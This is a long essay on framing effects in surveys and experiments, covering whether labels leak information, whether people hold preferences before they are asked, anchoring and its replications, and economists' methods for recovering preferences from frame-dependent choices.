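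In a second experiment, people who knew a lot about basketball showed a smaller framing effect. Leong and colleagues expected this because experts don't need to guess what is typical. But the averaging model from the beef experiments also predicts it, because in that model knowledge reduces a label's influence however the label works. In the first experiment, self-rated knowledge made no significant difference.

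The evidence would be stronger if the people best at drawing such inferences were also the most affected by frames. *How syntax promotes stereotypes* (Holmes, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern with a different kind of wording. "Girls are just as good as boys at math" asserts equality but treats boys as the standard. In the first of two experiments, 597 Americans read a report containing either sentences of this kind or the same sentences with the groups swapped, then said which group was naturally more skilled. Those who picked the group treated as the standard had scored 80% on a separate test of reading implications, against 70% for the rest.

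The same experiment shows how a sensible inference can mislead. The report described evidence that girls and boys perform equally well. Yet among people who did not name the key sentences as influencing their answer, 77% said that boys were more skilled when boys were the standard, compared with 35% when girls were. Among people who did name them, the figures were 51% and 29%. Some who named them may have noticed the implication and rejected it. That would fit the second experiment, in which people who named the sentences showed a smaller effect only when the sentences involved a stereotype.

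### Labels chosen at random

In most framing experiments a computer assigns the labels at random. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, accept that the choice of label therefore reveals nothing about the product. But participants usually don't know the labels are random, and in ordinary conversation they would be right to infer something about the product from a speaker's choice of label. If that inference drives the framing effect, telling participants that the labels were assigned at random should weaken it.

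The framing effect was as large as before when researchers told participants that a computer had picked the wording at random. It also did not change when the speaker in the story had a practical reason for using one label over the other. An associative account predicts this result, because "fat" brings grease to mind no matter who chose the word. The researchers suspected that people make the inference automatically and cannot apply what they know about the speaker. On either explanation, participants' answers depended on wording they had been told was meaningless.

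People adjust when they have reason to distrust the speaker. In a communication game, the speaker could see two cups of water and described one by how full or how empty it was. The listener could not see the other cup and guessed whether the described one was fuller or emptier. In one version both players gained from a correct guess, and in the other their interests were opposed.

| | Shared interests | Opposed interests |
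|---|---|---|
| Speaker used "full" for the fuller cup | 76% | 58% |
| Speaker used "full" for the emptier cup | 27% | 60% |
| Listener guessed "fuller" after "full" | 76% | 51% |
| Listener guessed "fuller" after "empty" | 33% | 50% |

When interests were opposed, the labels stopped carrying information and listeners stopped relying on them. When interests were shared, part of the pattern may have come from matching "full" in the message to "fuller" in the question. When the researchers asked about the hidden cup instead, pairs were just as likely to settle on the opposite code.

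The game measured guesses about cups, not preferences. Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025) studied preferences in *From preference shifts to information leaks*, which reports six preregistered experiments with 1,211 people, using descriptions such as a 90% chance of winning or a 10% chance of losing. The framing effect weakened consistently when the speaker was a competitor, but only occasionally when the speaker had less freedom to choose the frame. Associations alone do not explain the competitor result, since the words were the same whoever spoke them.

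So both mechanisms probably contribute to attribute framing. Survey respondents are unlikely to protect themselves as the players in the game did, because they have little reason to see the survey writer as a rival. They will tend to treat the wording as a hint even when the writer chose it by habit or at random.

### Reading "200" as "at least 200"

The argument from leakage is weaker for risky choices. Sher and McKenzie gave people complete descriptions of the two programmes in the disease problem, asked which they preferred, and had them describe both to a committee. Of those who preferred the sure option, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. The wording of the sure option therefore leaks the speaker's preference. But most speakers described the gamble in mixed terms, as a chance that 600 people will be saved and a chance that 600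 will die, whereas the standard experiment puts both options in the same frame. McKenzie and colleagues concede that nobody has shown why a speaker's use of "saved" for both options should favour the sure one.

The psychologist David Mandel proposed a different reason why the two versions may not be equivalent. People often use a number as a minimum, as in "visitors need £10 to get in". If "200 people will be saved" means at least 200, the sure option might save more than 200, but if "400 people will die" means at least 400, it might save fewer. Someone who reads the numbers this way can choose the sure option in the first version and the gamble in the second without contradicting herself.

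In a 2014 article, Mandel asked people how they had read the number in a similar problem involving 600 people in a war zone. Sixty-four percent said they had read it as "at least" that number. The usual framing effect appeared among them but not among those who had read the number as exact. Because he asked after they had chosen, some may have picked the reading that justified their choice. Mandel also added "exactly" to the original problem, and the effect disappeared.

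That second result did not replicate when Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson repeated the test for Data Colada. The framing effect persisted with "exactly" in the wording. McKenzie and colleagues add that framing effects occur in gambles for money, where "at least" is not a plausible reading. Mandel's reading also does not explain the effect that DeKay (2024) found with complete descriptions. It may explain why some people switch, but it does not account for all of the inconsistency.

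### Valuing one act under two descriptions

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez defends some framing effects without relying on hidden information. His main example is Agamemnon, the Greek commander whose fleet cannot sail for Troy until he sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis. Agamemnon prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people. He also prefers failing them to murdering his daughter. Yet he knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act.

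Bermúdez argues that this pattern can be rational because people prefer things for reasons, and some reasons are visible only under a particular description. Someone facing a complicated decision should consider all the relevant reasons, so she should look at it under more than one description. If the reasons conflict and she has no principle for weighing them, her preferences will differ between descriptions even though she has overlooked nothing.

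Even if Agamemnon should be moved by both descriptions, his preferences may still be irrational, because he has to act once and the descriptions do not settle how. Bermúdez's argument also covers few of the cases that concern market researchers. Kühberger notes that it is harder to defend different preferences for a project with a 70% chance of success and one with a 30% chance of failure. Bermúdez himself excludes the classic experiments because, he says, participants in them typically fail to notice that the options are the same. His argument fits the airline tickets better, since a Republican who refused to pay a "carbon tax" but would have paid a "carbon offset" may have had a political objection that only the first description brought to mind.

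### Whether people want to be consistent

McKenzie and colleagues point out that Kahneman and Tversky published no data to support their report that people want to give consistent answers. In a 1993 study, among people who had shown a framing effect in the disease problem, 69% in one experiment and 47% in another said that both versions should get the same answer, while the rest saw no error.

McKenzie and colleagues asked people to rate how lean some beef was compared with other beef on the market, once when it was described as "85% lean" and once as "15% fat", in either order. The two ratings differed for 45% of participants. After seeing both descriptions side by side, only 15% of all participants changed a rating. When asked how reasonable it is to respond differently to the two descriptions, participants who had done so gave an average of 6.4 on an 11-point scale, just above the midpoint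 of 6, and the others gave 3.3. Almost nobody was persuaded to change their ratings of the beef by reading an argument for each side.

People may just be defending the answers they have already given, but a supporter of premise 3 can no longer assume that respondents would reject their answers if they saw both wordings.

### What happens when people see both labels

A survey writer could avoid choosing a frame by printing both labels, as in "85% lean, 15% fat". Everyone would then read the same description, so the difference between groups would disappear. One might expect the rating to fall midway between those for the two single labels, with the good and bad associations offsetting each other.

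The experiments in *Double Attribute Frames* found a stable pattern across different settings, numbers, labels and questions, but it was not the pattern that the associative account predicts. Leong and colleagues cite an earlier finding that people rate things relatively favourably when they see both labels, and their own results agree. Their third group, who read both labels, gave the basketball player an average rating of about 5, close to the 4.93 from people who read only "made" and well above the 3.42 from people who read only "missed". The third group also had an estimate of what was typical, so the labels were not the only difference between the groups. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat a rating under both labels as a neutral baseline for judging the effect of each single label.

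### What the two groups were rating

If a label leaks information, the value of the option to the person, v, can differ between labels because it depends on what she believes about the product. The equation r = v + b + e treats v as the same under both. Someone who reads "75% lean" may assume the beef is leaner than most, while someone who reads "25% fat" may assume it is fattier than most. The two groups are then in effect answering different questions, and both can accurately report what they think of the beef they have in mind.

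Premise 3 is therefore false as a general claim about attribute framing, because some of the change in judgement is a response to a difference that ought to matter. The premise is better supported for risky choices, where there is little evidence that the wording leaks information. Premise 4 also needs amending, because two conflicting answers may come from two different beliefs rather than from a misstated or missing preference.

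This does little to help a company that wants to know what its beef is worth to people. The same beef cannot be both leaner and fattier than most, so at least one group has a false belief about it, and the company does not know how much that belief moved the ratings. The company can reduce the problem by telling respondents how much fat ordinary ground beef contains, which would leave them less to infer from the label, although any effect of the associations would remain. In the basketball experiment, ratings fell steeply as the typical player's stated record improved, with a correlation of −0.77, which suggests that respondents rely heavily on such a figure when they have it.

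## Whether people have a preference before they are asked

Suppose a company tells its respondents how much fat ordinary beef contains, so that the labels no longer suggest different things about the meat, but the ratings still depend on the label. By Premise 4, either people have a preference and at least one answer misstates it, or they have no preference. A better question might uncover a preference, but only if people have one.

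### Three accounts of an unstable answer

The most optimistic account is that each person has a stable preference and reports it with error. A shopper knows roughly what a loaf of rye is worth to her but sometimes misreads a question or ticks the wrong box. Many psychologists believe instead that people often have constructed preferences, which they form as they answer, using whatever the question brings to mind. The shopper cares about health, taste and money but has never combined them into a judgement of this loaf. Or she might have a non-attitude, meaning that she has no opinion and answers only because someone asked.

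These accounts make different predictions:

| Account | Same question again | Reworded question | Other behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable preference with error | Answers scatter around one value | Answers scatter around the same value | Answers predict it, especially when averaged |
| Constructed preference | Similar answers if the same things come to mind | Answers shift in a predictable direction | Answers predict it if the situation brings the same things to mind |
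| Non-attitude | Answers change at random, unless the person remembers the last one | Answers change at random or follow a hint in the wording | Answers do not predict it |

In the framing experiments, labels shift answers in a predictable direction, so the variation can't be purely random error. But a defender of stable preferences can allow for a systematic bias by writing r = v + b + e, where r is a person's answer, v is the option's value to her, b is the bias and e is random error. The disagreement is then about whether v exists before she answers.

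### Answers that wander between interviews

The best-known evidence for non-attitudes comes from politics. In a 1964 essay, the political scientist Philip Converse analysed a survey that had asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, when 10 in 20 would do so by chance. One question asked whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business. People's answers to it were about as consistent over four years as over two, but if people had been gradually changing their minds, their answers would have been less consistent over the longer gap. Converse concluded that a small group held firm opinions on that question and the rest answered as if tossing a coin.

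The 13 in 20 fits that account, but it also fits a more flattering one. If a share q of people hold firm opinions and the others toss coins, the share taking the same side twice is

q + (1 − q)/2

This equals 65% when q is 30%. Now suppose that everyone holds a firm opinion and each answer has a probability e of being wrong. Two answers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the share is

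(1 − e)² + e²

This equals 65% when e is about 23%. Even a third interview would not distinguish the two accounts, because under both, 47.5% of people would take the same side all three times. In 1975 the political scientist Christopher Achen defended the second account. He attributed most of the instability to vague questions. After correcting for measurement error, he estimated that people's opinions were fairly stable.

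A person who answers the same question differently on different occasions may therefore still have an opinion, even though any single answer is a poor guide to it. Changing how the question is asked tells us more about whether she has one, because random error should not favour one option under one method and a different option under another.

### Choosing one bet and pricing another higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, had students choose between pairs of bets and later put a price on each bet separately. One pair was:

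- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

The two bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. Students often chose the bet with the high chance of winning but put a higher price on the bet with the large prize. In the first experiment, 173 students imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Of these, 127 asked more for the large-prize bet every time they had chosen the high-chance bet. The opposite reversal, choosing the large-prize bet but asking more for the high-chance bet, was rare, and 144 students never made it.

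Indifference does not explain the pattern. The students rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 4. When they chose the high-chance bet, their ratings averaged 3.10 if their prices later contradicted the choice and 3.06 if the prices confirmed it.

Random mistakes are not a good explanation either. Suppose that mistakes are less common than correct answers, and equally common whichever bet a person prefers. Then the type of bet that people more often prefer should come out ahead under both methods. In all three experiments, the high-chance bet was ahead in the choices and behind in the prices:

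| Experiment | Chose the high-chance bet | Priced it higher |
|---|---|---|
| Imaginary bets, selling prices | 51% | 12% |
| Imaginary bets, buying prices | 53% | 39% |
| Real bets, selling prices | 57% | 30% |

The 51% is so close to half that error could explain the first experiment if the students were guessing, but they said they felt strongly about their choices. In the third experiment, 14 students played the bets for money on a roulette wheel. Lichtenstein and Slovic reminded them of their earlier answers and invited them to change their minds before giving a final one, so carelessness is unlikely.

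Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that a person setting a price starts from the amount she could win and adjusts it down for the odds and the possible loss, usually by too little. A person choosing between two bets has no such starting point. Their second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supports this. The relative size of the prizes affected only the prices people set, and the difference in possible losses affected only the choices they made.

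In a taped interview, Lichtenstein pressed a student about his answers. He had chosen the high-chance bet over the high-prize bet three times and priced it at 400 points each time, but his final price for the high-prize bet was 550. She pointed out that he should then be willing to buy the high-prize bet for 550 points, swap it for the high-chance bet, and sell that back for 401. He would have lost 149 points and own neither bet, and she could repeat the cycle indefinitely. He saw the problem immediately and said he might change something, but he could not find a change he believed in. A price of 399 for the high-prize bet felt too low, and he would still be happier playing the high-chance bet.

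This student gave much the same answers each time, so he did not have a non-attitude. Each method of asking produced its own stable answer, as one would expect if he constructed his preference to suit the task. But he never wavered about which bet he would rather play, so he may have had a real preference that the pricing task distorted.

In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott varied the method to see whether the preference reversals would go away. They persisted, according to Collins and James (2015).

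### Seeing options together or apart

People's answers also depend on how many options they see at once. In 1998 the behavioural scientist Christopher Hsee asked people to price sets of dinnerware. One set had 24 pieces, all intact. The other had the same 24 pieces, plus seven more intact ones and nine broken ones. People who saw both sets offered slightly more for the larger one, about $32 against $30. People who saw only one set offered about $23 if it was the larger one and about $33 if it was the smaller one.

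Hsee's explanation is that some features are hard to judge in isolation. Few people know whether 24 pieces is a lot for a set of dinnerware, but anyone can see that broken cups are bad. In a 2023 replication, people who saw only the smaller set again valued it more highly than people who saw only the larger set valued theirs. When people saw both sets, their preference for the larger one was not statistically significant.

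The dinnerware experiment is good evidence that people decide what they would pay based on whatever is easy to judge. It is weaker evidence that they have no preference, because the larger set contains everything in the smaller one, and a buyer can throw the broken pieces away. Most people presumably want more usable plates however they are asked, but seeing one set alone makes that preference hard to apply.

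An experiment on political candidates is harder to explain in this way. One candidate would bring 1,000 jobs to the district, and another would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drink-driving. People judged the first candidate more favourably when they saw the candidates separately, but preferred the second when they compared the two. Neither candidate is better in every respect, so there is no obvious way to tell which answer is closer to people's values.

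### The order in which reasons come to mind

Query theory, which psychologists introduced in 2007, describes how people might construct a preference. A person deciding whether to buy the more expensive airline ticket asks herself a series of questions, such as "why should I pay more?" and "why should I pay less?" Recalling reasons for the first question makes it harder to recall reasons for the second, so the option she considers first gets more support. A frame changes her choice by changing which question she asks first. The experiment with the "carbon tax" and "carbon offset" labels tested this idea by having people type out their thoughts before choosing.

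Query theory predicts that a frame should have less influence if researchers control the order in which people consider reasons, for example by having everyone start with the reasons the frame would normally make them think of second. *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (Composto, Duncan and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 27 papers. Changing the order cut the framing effect from d = 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.09) to d = 0.39 (0.25 to 0.53). Frames also changed the order in which people thought of reasons (d = 0.34).

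These results support construction more directly than a preference reversal does, because the researchers intervened on a step in the process instead of inferring it from the answers. They also suggest that order is only part of the mechanism, because more than 40% of the framing effect remained when the researchers controlled the order of people's thoughts. Asking people to start with the case for one option may also hint that the researcher favours it. People's explanations do not always show what influenced their choices, since they sometimes give reasons for a choice they never made.

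On this theory, a preference that a person constructs need not be arbitrary. The traveller's concerns about money and the climate may be fully stable, even if the weight she gives each depends on which she thinks of first.

### Arbitrary prices in an orderly pattern

Anchoring experiments, in which people see a number before they name a price, suggest that the price can be arbitrary. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products and had them turn the last two digits of their social security numbers into a price. The students said whether they would buy each product at that price, then stated the most they would pay for it.

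The purchases could be real. Under one of the rules, a student bought the product at a randomly drawn price if that price was below her stated maximum. Stating too little could cost her a good deal and stating too much could commit her to a bad one, so her best strategy was to be truthful. These are the average maximum prices for the fifth of students with the lowest digits and the fifth with the highest:

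| Product | Lowest digits | Highest digits |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 |

Each fifth contained only about 11 students, so the ratios are imprecise, but the digits correlated significantly with the price of every product. The students' rankings were much more consistent, with more than 95% valuing the keyboard above the trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one.

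Ariely and colleagues call this pattern coherent arbitrariness. They suggest that a person starts with a range of acceptable prices, perhaps $5 to $30 for the ordinary wine and $10 to $50 for the rare one. If her digits are 25, she can't decide from this range alone whether to buy the ordinary wine at $25. If she says yes, for whatever reason, she then has to value the rare wine at more than $25 to be consistent. An economist who saw only her later answers would find sensible preferences and couldn't tell that they rested on an arbitrary first answer.

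Later experiments replaced the products with an unpleasant noise, which had no market price for people to remember. Participants heard 30 seconds of it, considered whether they would listen again for a given sum, and then said how much they would need to be paid to hear noises of different lengths. In one experiment, people who had considered 50 cents asked for 60 cents on average, while those who had considered 10 cents asked for 40. The two groups' prices did not converge over nine rounds, although tasting beef does weaken the effect of its label. Both groups still asked for more money when the noise was longer.

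The anchors had less effect on comparisons than on the payments people demanded. In another experiment, participants also ranked the noise against ten everyday annoyances, such as just missing a bus or buying spoiled milk. People with high and low anchors demanded different payments but gave the noise about the same rank. In a smaller test, the anchor did not significantly affect whether people preferred the noise to having a finger squeezed in a vise. But anchors also affected trades that didn't involve money. In a sixth experiment, people traded the noise against an unpleasant drink, and the longest noise they would accept averaged 82 seconds after an anchor of one minute and 162 seconds after an anchor of three minutes.

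Ariely and colleagues relate their results to surveys about public goods. In one such survey, people said they would pay about as much to clean up a single polluted lake in Ontario as to clean up all of them. The amounts people give depend much more on quantity when the same person prices both quantities than when different people price each one, even for everyday goods like toilet paper and tuna. A respondent may be sure that more clean lakes are better without having a price for any number of them.

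### The dispute over the replication

Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the first noise experiment with 116 students in Bologna. The results compare as follows, with payments in US cents for the original and euro cents for the replication:

| | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment after 10-cent anchor | 39.8 | 19.6 |
| Average payment after 50-cent anchor | 59.6 | 25.2 |
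| Increase | 50% | 29% |
| Effect size (g) | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| 95% confidence interval for g | 0.50 to 1.38 | −0.19 to 0.71 |

The difference in Bologna was not statistically significant (p = 0.253). Maniadis and colleagues had capped very high answers, as the original study did, and the difference disappeared when they removed the cap.

Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, deny that this was a failed replication. They argue that the study was too imprecise to tell a sizeable effect from none. Nearly half of the answers were 10 cents or less, which left little room for a low anchor to reduce them, and rounding to the nearest five cents can hide a small difference. The length of the noise also had less effect in Bologna than in the original study, and the ratio of the anchor's effect to the length's effect was similar in both.

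They are right about the precision. Only 76 of the students saw either anchor, which gave the study little better than an even chance of detecting an effect of 0.5. Maniadis and colleagues say their own evidence is not conclusive. Lynch, Bradlow and colleagues (2015), in *Reflections on the replication corner*, go further and argue that the new data should make people more confident that the effect is above zero. The standardised figures for this experiment do not support this. Averaging the two results gives a g of about 0.60, which is 3.8 standard errors above zero, whereas the original alone was 4.2 above. The combined evidence still favours a real effect, but a smaller one than the original study found.

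Ariely's two retractions and the loss of some original data are another reason not to rely on the 2003 paper alone. In September 2026 a journal retracted a 2002 paper by Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch after Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson found signs of tampering in the data. Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted* reports that this was Ariely's second retraction, and that he said the data could not be trusted but was not sure how this had happened. Neither retraction concerns the anchoring experiments, but the original data for the noise experiment that Maniadis and colleagues repeated are lost, so nobody can check them.

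Independent studies of consumer products are therefore more useful. An American replication in 2012 found no effect of random numbers on the prices of six products, while a Swedish one found an effect for five of six. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, tried to explain the disagreement by varying the type of number and the way they recruited students, but neither made a significant difference. In their first experiment, with 116 students, each extra dollar in the anchor raised the average price by 19 cents (95% confidence interval 12 to 26). Someone who drew 80 would offer about $11 more than someone who drew 20, for products that students priced at $29 on average.

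The wider literature also suggests that the effect is real but varies with the conditions. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, estimates a large average effect (g = 0.83) across all kinds of judgement. It finds smaller or no effects when the anchor is a random number or when people have incentives to answer well, and the original product experiment had both features. Yoon and colleagues add that field experiments with real payments have found weak effects or none. An arbitrary number can shift what people say they would pay, but the threefold differences found in 2003 are not a good guide to the size of the shift.

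### Plott's case for discovered preferences

Plott, whose own experiment had failed to eliminate preference reversals, later gave the best-known defence of stable preferences. His discovered preference hypothesis, published in 1996, is that people have consistent preferences but need practice, feedback and a reason to care before their choices reflect them. On this view, people new to a task answer impulsively, and most laboratory experiments and surveys record those early answers.

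Markets give people practice and feedback, and there is evidence that this reduces preference reversals. Collins and James report that James Cox and Grether made reversals less frequent in 1996 by having people bid for gambles repeatedly in auctions. In some experiments with repetition and feedback, the remaining reversals went about equally often in both directions, as random mistakes would.

Traders outside the laboratory show a similar pattern. In a 2003 study, the economist John List, a co-author of the Bologna replication, gave people at a sports-card show one of two collectibles at random and offered to swap it for the other. If owning an item does not affect how much people like it, about half should swap. Close to half of the professional dealers swapped, but fewer than a quarter of ordinary collectors did. Ordinary collectors who traded frequently behaved much more like dealers.

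Beblo, Beninger and Markowsky (2017), in *It's education, not gender*, found that anchors had more influence on the wage demands of people with less education and less work experience. This fits Plott's view, although people with long careers differ from others in many ways besides practice.

Consistent choices in markets need not come from a preference that existed all along, because a trader who remembers her past prices and sticks to them will also look consistent. A sharper test is to start people from different anchors and see whether practice brings them to the same price. Ariely and colleagues tried this by auctioning the noise among groups of six to eight people. Bids within each group became more alike, but the high-anchor and low-anchor groups did not move towards a common price. Each group ended with a market price that looked settled but depended on the number they had started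 with.

That auction had only 53 participants and nine rounds, and the noise was a strange thing to buy and sell, so it does not refute Plott. A later experiment on wine was meant to test whether trading weakens anchoring, but its transparently random anchor had no effect in the first place, even in a large sample. Trading did make valuations within each group more alike. The bidders may have been learning what the wine was worth to them or copying each other.

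Plott's hypothesis is most convincing for things that people buy often and experience soon afterwards. Someone who buys the same bread every week finds out whether it was worth the money and can try another kind if it wasn't. Someone who says in a survey what she would pay to protect a distant marsh gets no such correction, and may answer the question only once in her life.

### Which questions have a preference behind them

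The business students had a firm ranking of the keyboard and the trackball but apparently no exact price in mind for either. They could report the ranking accurately, but the prices they gave depended partly on a number they had just written down. Premise 4 is therefore too stark in allowing only a misstated preference or no preference at all.

People are most likely to have a preference before they are asked if they have often chosen between similar things and experienced the results. A prior preference is also more likely if they can compare the options directly and easily judge the difference. When a shopper in this position says which of two loaves she prefers, she is probably reporting a preference she already had, even if she sometimes reports it wrongly.

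A survey respondent usually has no exact price in mind. For a familiar product, she may have a range, and she will reliably reject prices well outside it. For a marsh she has never seen, the range may be so wide that the survey largely determines her answer, although her concern for wildlife may be real. On a technical policy she has never thought about, she may have even less to draw on, and a "don't know" option would capture her view better than a forced answer.

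A range is therefore often more accurate than a single number for v in the equation. The prices for "80% lean" and "20% fat" beef, which differ by 8 cents, could both fall within the range that a shopper finds acceptable. Neither price would then be wrong about what the beef is worth to her, and a more careful survey would not find a truer price between them.

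## Recovering preferences from choices that depend on the frame

Even if some respondents have a preference before anyone asks, an analyst still has to infer it from conflicting answers. According to premise 4, the analyst cannot tell from the answers alone whether a person has misstated a preference or has none. Economists have several methods for learning more, all of which start by recording the frame along with the choice.

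### Adding the frame to the model of choice

Standard theory describes a choice by the set of options, A, and the option the person picks. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, add the frame, f, so that each choice is made from a pair (A, f). They define a frame as observable information that affects the choice but is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options. Examples are the order of candidates on a ballot and which option an online shop marks as the default.

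An economist who ignores the frame can lose all the information in the data. In one of Salant and Rubinstein's models, a shopper multiplies the value of each product by the number of advertisements for it and picks the product with the highest result. If product A is worth 3 to her and product B is worth 2, she picks A when each has one advertisement (3 against 2), but picks B when B has two and A has one (3 against 4). Enough advertising would make her pick any product, so her purchases alone show only that she sometimes buys each one. But an economist who knew her method and the number of advertisements could work out from these two choices that she values A more than B, though less than twice as much.

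In another model, the shopper considers only the first few products that catch her eye and picks her favourite among them. Offered two products, she chooses the more eye-catching one if she considers only one, and the one she likes better if she considers both. If the economist doesn't know how many she considered, the ranking by how eye-catching the products are and the ranking by how much she likes them play the same role in the data, so her choices don't show which one is her preference.

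In both models, the economist recovers the preference by combining the choices with a theory of how the frame works. This is a weakness for many framing effects, because several theories fit the same choices and each may imply a different preference.

### Bernheim and Rangel's rule

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a rule that needs no such theory. Option x counts as better than option y if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the frame and whatever else is on offer. On their view, one can respect people's choices simply because they are choices, without supposing that they reflect a hidden preference.

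The weakness of the rule is the word "never". Suppose that Ann ranks three options consistently under any one frame, but that her ranking changes between frames. The table adds one frame at a time:

| Frames tested | Ann's ranking under the newest frame | What follows from the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | A beats B, A beats C, B beats C |
| 2 | B, A, C | A beats C, B beats C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B beats C |
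| 4 | C, B, A | Nothing |

Considering a new frame never adds a conclusion about what a consumer prefers, and a single contrary frame removes a conclusion however many other frames support it. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that if a theory covered every conceivable choice situation, conflicting choices might make choice almost useless as a guide.

How much of people's preferences Bernheim and Rangel's rule can recover depends on how much the frames change their choices. Bernheim and Rangel apply the rule to the anchoring experiments, treating each anchor as a frame. Suppose a student would pay at most $9 for a trackball after seeing a low number and at most $26 after seeing a high one. By the rule, the trackball is better for her than any sum below $9 and worse than any sum above $26, but the rule gives no ranking between those prices. If the anchor had moved her price by only 50 cents,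 the unranked range would hardly matter. Bernheim and Rangel prove more generally that their rule approaches the standard one as the inconsistencies shrink.

They also prove that the rule never ranks options in a circle, with A better than B, B better than C and C better than A. Among rules that never overrule a choice, none ranks more pairs than theirs, so an analyst who wants to rank more pairs has to disregard some of the person's choices.

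Bernheim and Rangel allow analysts to discount a choice when the person misunderstood the options. In their example, someone picks x after hearing the options described, but y when part of the description is in writing. If the room was too dark to read in, the choice of x is the better guide. Similarly, American visitors to Britain who look the wrong way and step in front of a car do not want to be hit. Analysts could also discount the choices of any participants in the medicine experiment who misread the success rate, and perhaps those of shoppers if the label gave them a false belief about the beef.

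Two other ways of settling a conflict are less convincing. An analyst could side with whichever choice the person makes under most frames, but the count is arbitrary because minor variations on a frame are easy to invent. People may also understand the options best under a rare frame. Or the analyst could ask the person which of her choices should count. Bernheim and Rangel reply that her answer is just one more choice, and that nothing in the choices gives it a higher status than the others.

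### What people reveal by choosing against the frame

Applying Bernheim and Rangel's rule to one person requires her choices under several frames, and most framing experiments show each participant only one. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, developed a method for such experiments. It covers two options and two frames, one favouring each option, and it relies on four assumptions:

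1. The frame does not change which option a person prefers.
2. The people who see one frame are similar to those who see the other, as they will be if the researcher assigns frames at random.
3. A person who would choose the same option under both frames prefers that option.
4. The frame never pushes anyone the wrong way. Nobody chooses A only when the frame favours B.

Suppose 70% of people choose A under the frame favouring A, and 50% choose A under the frame favouring B. By the fourth assumption, anyone who chooses A when the frame favours B would also choose it when the frame favours A. So 50% of people choose A under either frame. By the same reasoning, the 30% who choose B when the frame favours A choose B under either frame. The remaining 20% choose whichever option the frame favours.

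| Frame favours A | Frame favours B | Share of people |
|---|---|---|
| Choose A | Choose A | 50% |
| Choose B | Choose B | 30% |
| Choose A | Choose B | 20% |
| Choose B | Choose A | 0% (by assumption 4) |

The first two rows are the frame-consistent choosers, who make up 80% of the population. By the third assumption, the share of them who prefer A is

50 / (50 + 30) = 62.5%

The method does not identify any individual as frame-consistent, but it gives the size of the group and the balance of opinion within it.

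Averaging the results from the two versions of the question would give 60%. Frame-followers choose A in one version and B in the other, whatever they prefer, which pulls the average towards 50%. Goldin and Reck point out that this could matter in a referendum that needs more than a simple majority. If half the voters saw each wording and the threshold was 61%, the measure would fail even though 62.5% of the voters unaffected by the wording supported it.

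The data put only loose limits on the share of all people who prefer A. If every frame-follower prefers either A or B, that share could be as low as 50% (if all the followers prefer B) or as high as 70% (if they all prefer A). These limits are the shares who chose A under the two frames, so a weaker framing effect gives a narrower range.

The larger the framing effect, the less precisely the method can recover preferences. In the original disease problem, the share who prefer the sure option could be anywhere from 22% to 72%, so the majority preference is unknown. If we treat DeKay's averages over four problems as a single choice, the range with complete descriptions is only 65% to 75%, so a clear majority prefers the sure option. Among frame-consistent choosers, the share is about 72%.

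### When the assumptions fail

The estimate depends heavily on the fourth assumption. Suppose the word "tax" puts off most of the travellers it affects but attracts a few who think a tax sounds more serious than an offset. In the data, those few would look like frame-consistent choosers, half for each option, and would pull the estimate towards 50%. In the worked example, if one person in ten moved the wrong way, 40% would always choose A and 20% would always choose B, so the share preferring A among frame-consistent choosers would be 67%, not 62.5%. If assumption 4 fails, the 62.5% is therefore a minimum.

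The limits for the whole population become almost useless, because anywhere from 20% to 100% of people could prefer A. Up to 80% could therefore prefer B, even though B won a majority under neither frame. Researchers can check whether any subgroup moves in the unexpected direction, which would be a warning sign, but they cannot confirm the assumption without seeing the same people under both frames.

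The first assumption fails if the frame gives people relevant information. Goldin and Reck consider the possibility that employees take automatic enrolment in a pension as advice from their employer. The third assumption fails if people make the same mistake under both frames. Someone who always puts off saving because she overvalues money today may refuse a pension however the company presents it, and the method would count her as preferring not to have one. The method removes only errors caused by the frames a researcher has compared. A third frame might also turn some of the 80% into frame-followers.

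### What it takes to learn about the frame-followers

To narrow the range for everyone, a researcher has to assume something about how the preferences of frame-followers compare with those of frame-consistent choosers. If the two groups have the same preferences, 62.5% of all choosers prefer A. But people may follow a frame because they care or know little about the choice, and such people may also have different preferences from frame-consistent choosers.

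Goldin and Reck show how much depends on this with data from a large American company that changed its pension plan in April 1998. New employees had previously had to sign up. After the change, the company enrolled them unless they opted out, and participation rose from 49.1% to 85.9%. So about 63% of employees were frame-consistent, and 77.7% of those preferred to enrol. The estimates for all employees vary with the assumptions:

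| Assumption | Share of all employees who prefer to enrol |
|---|---|
| Some employees may move against the default | 35% to 100% |
| Nobody moves against the default | 49% to 86% |
| As above, and default-followers are no keener to enrol than the rest | 49% to 78% |
| As above, and default-followers have the same preferences as the rest | 78% |
| As above, but only among employees of the same pay, age, sex and race | 75% |
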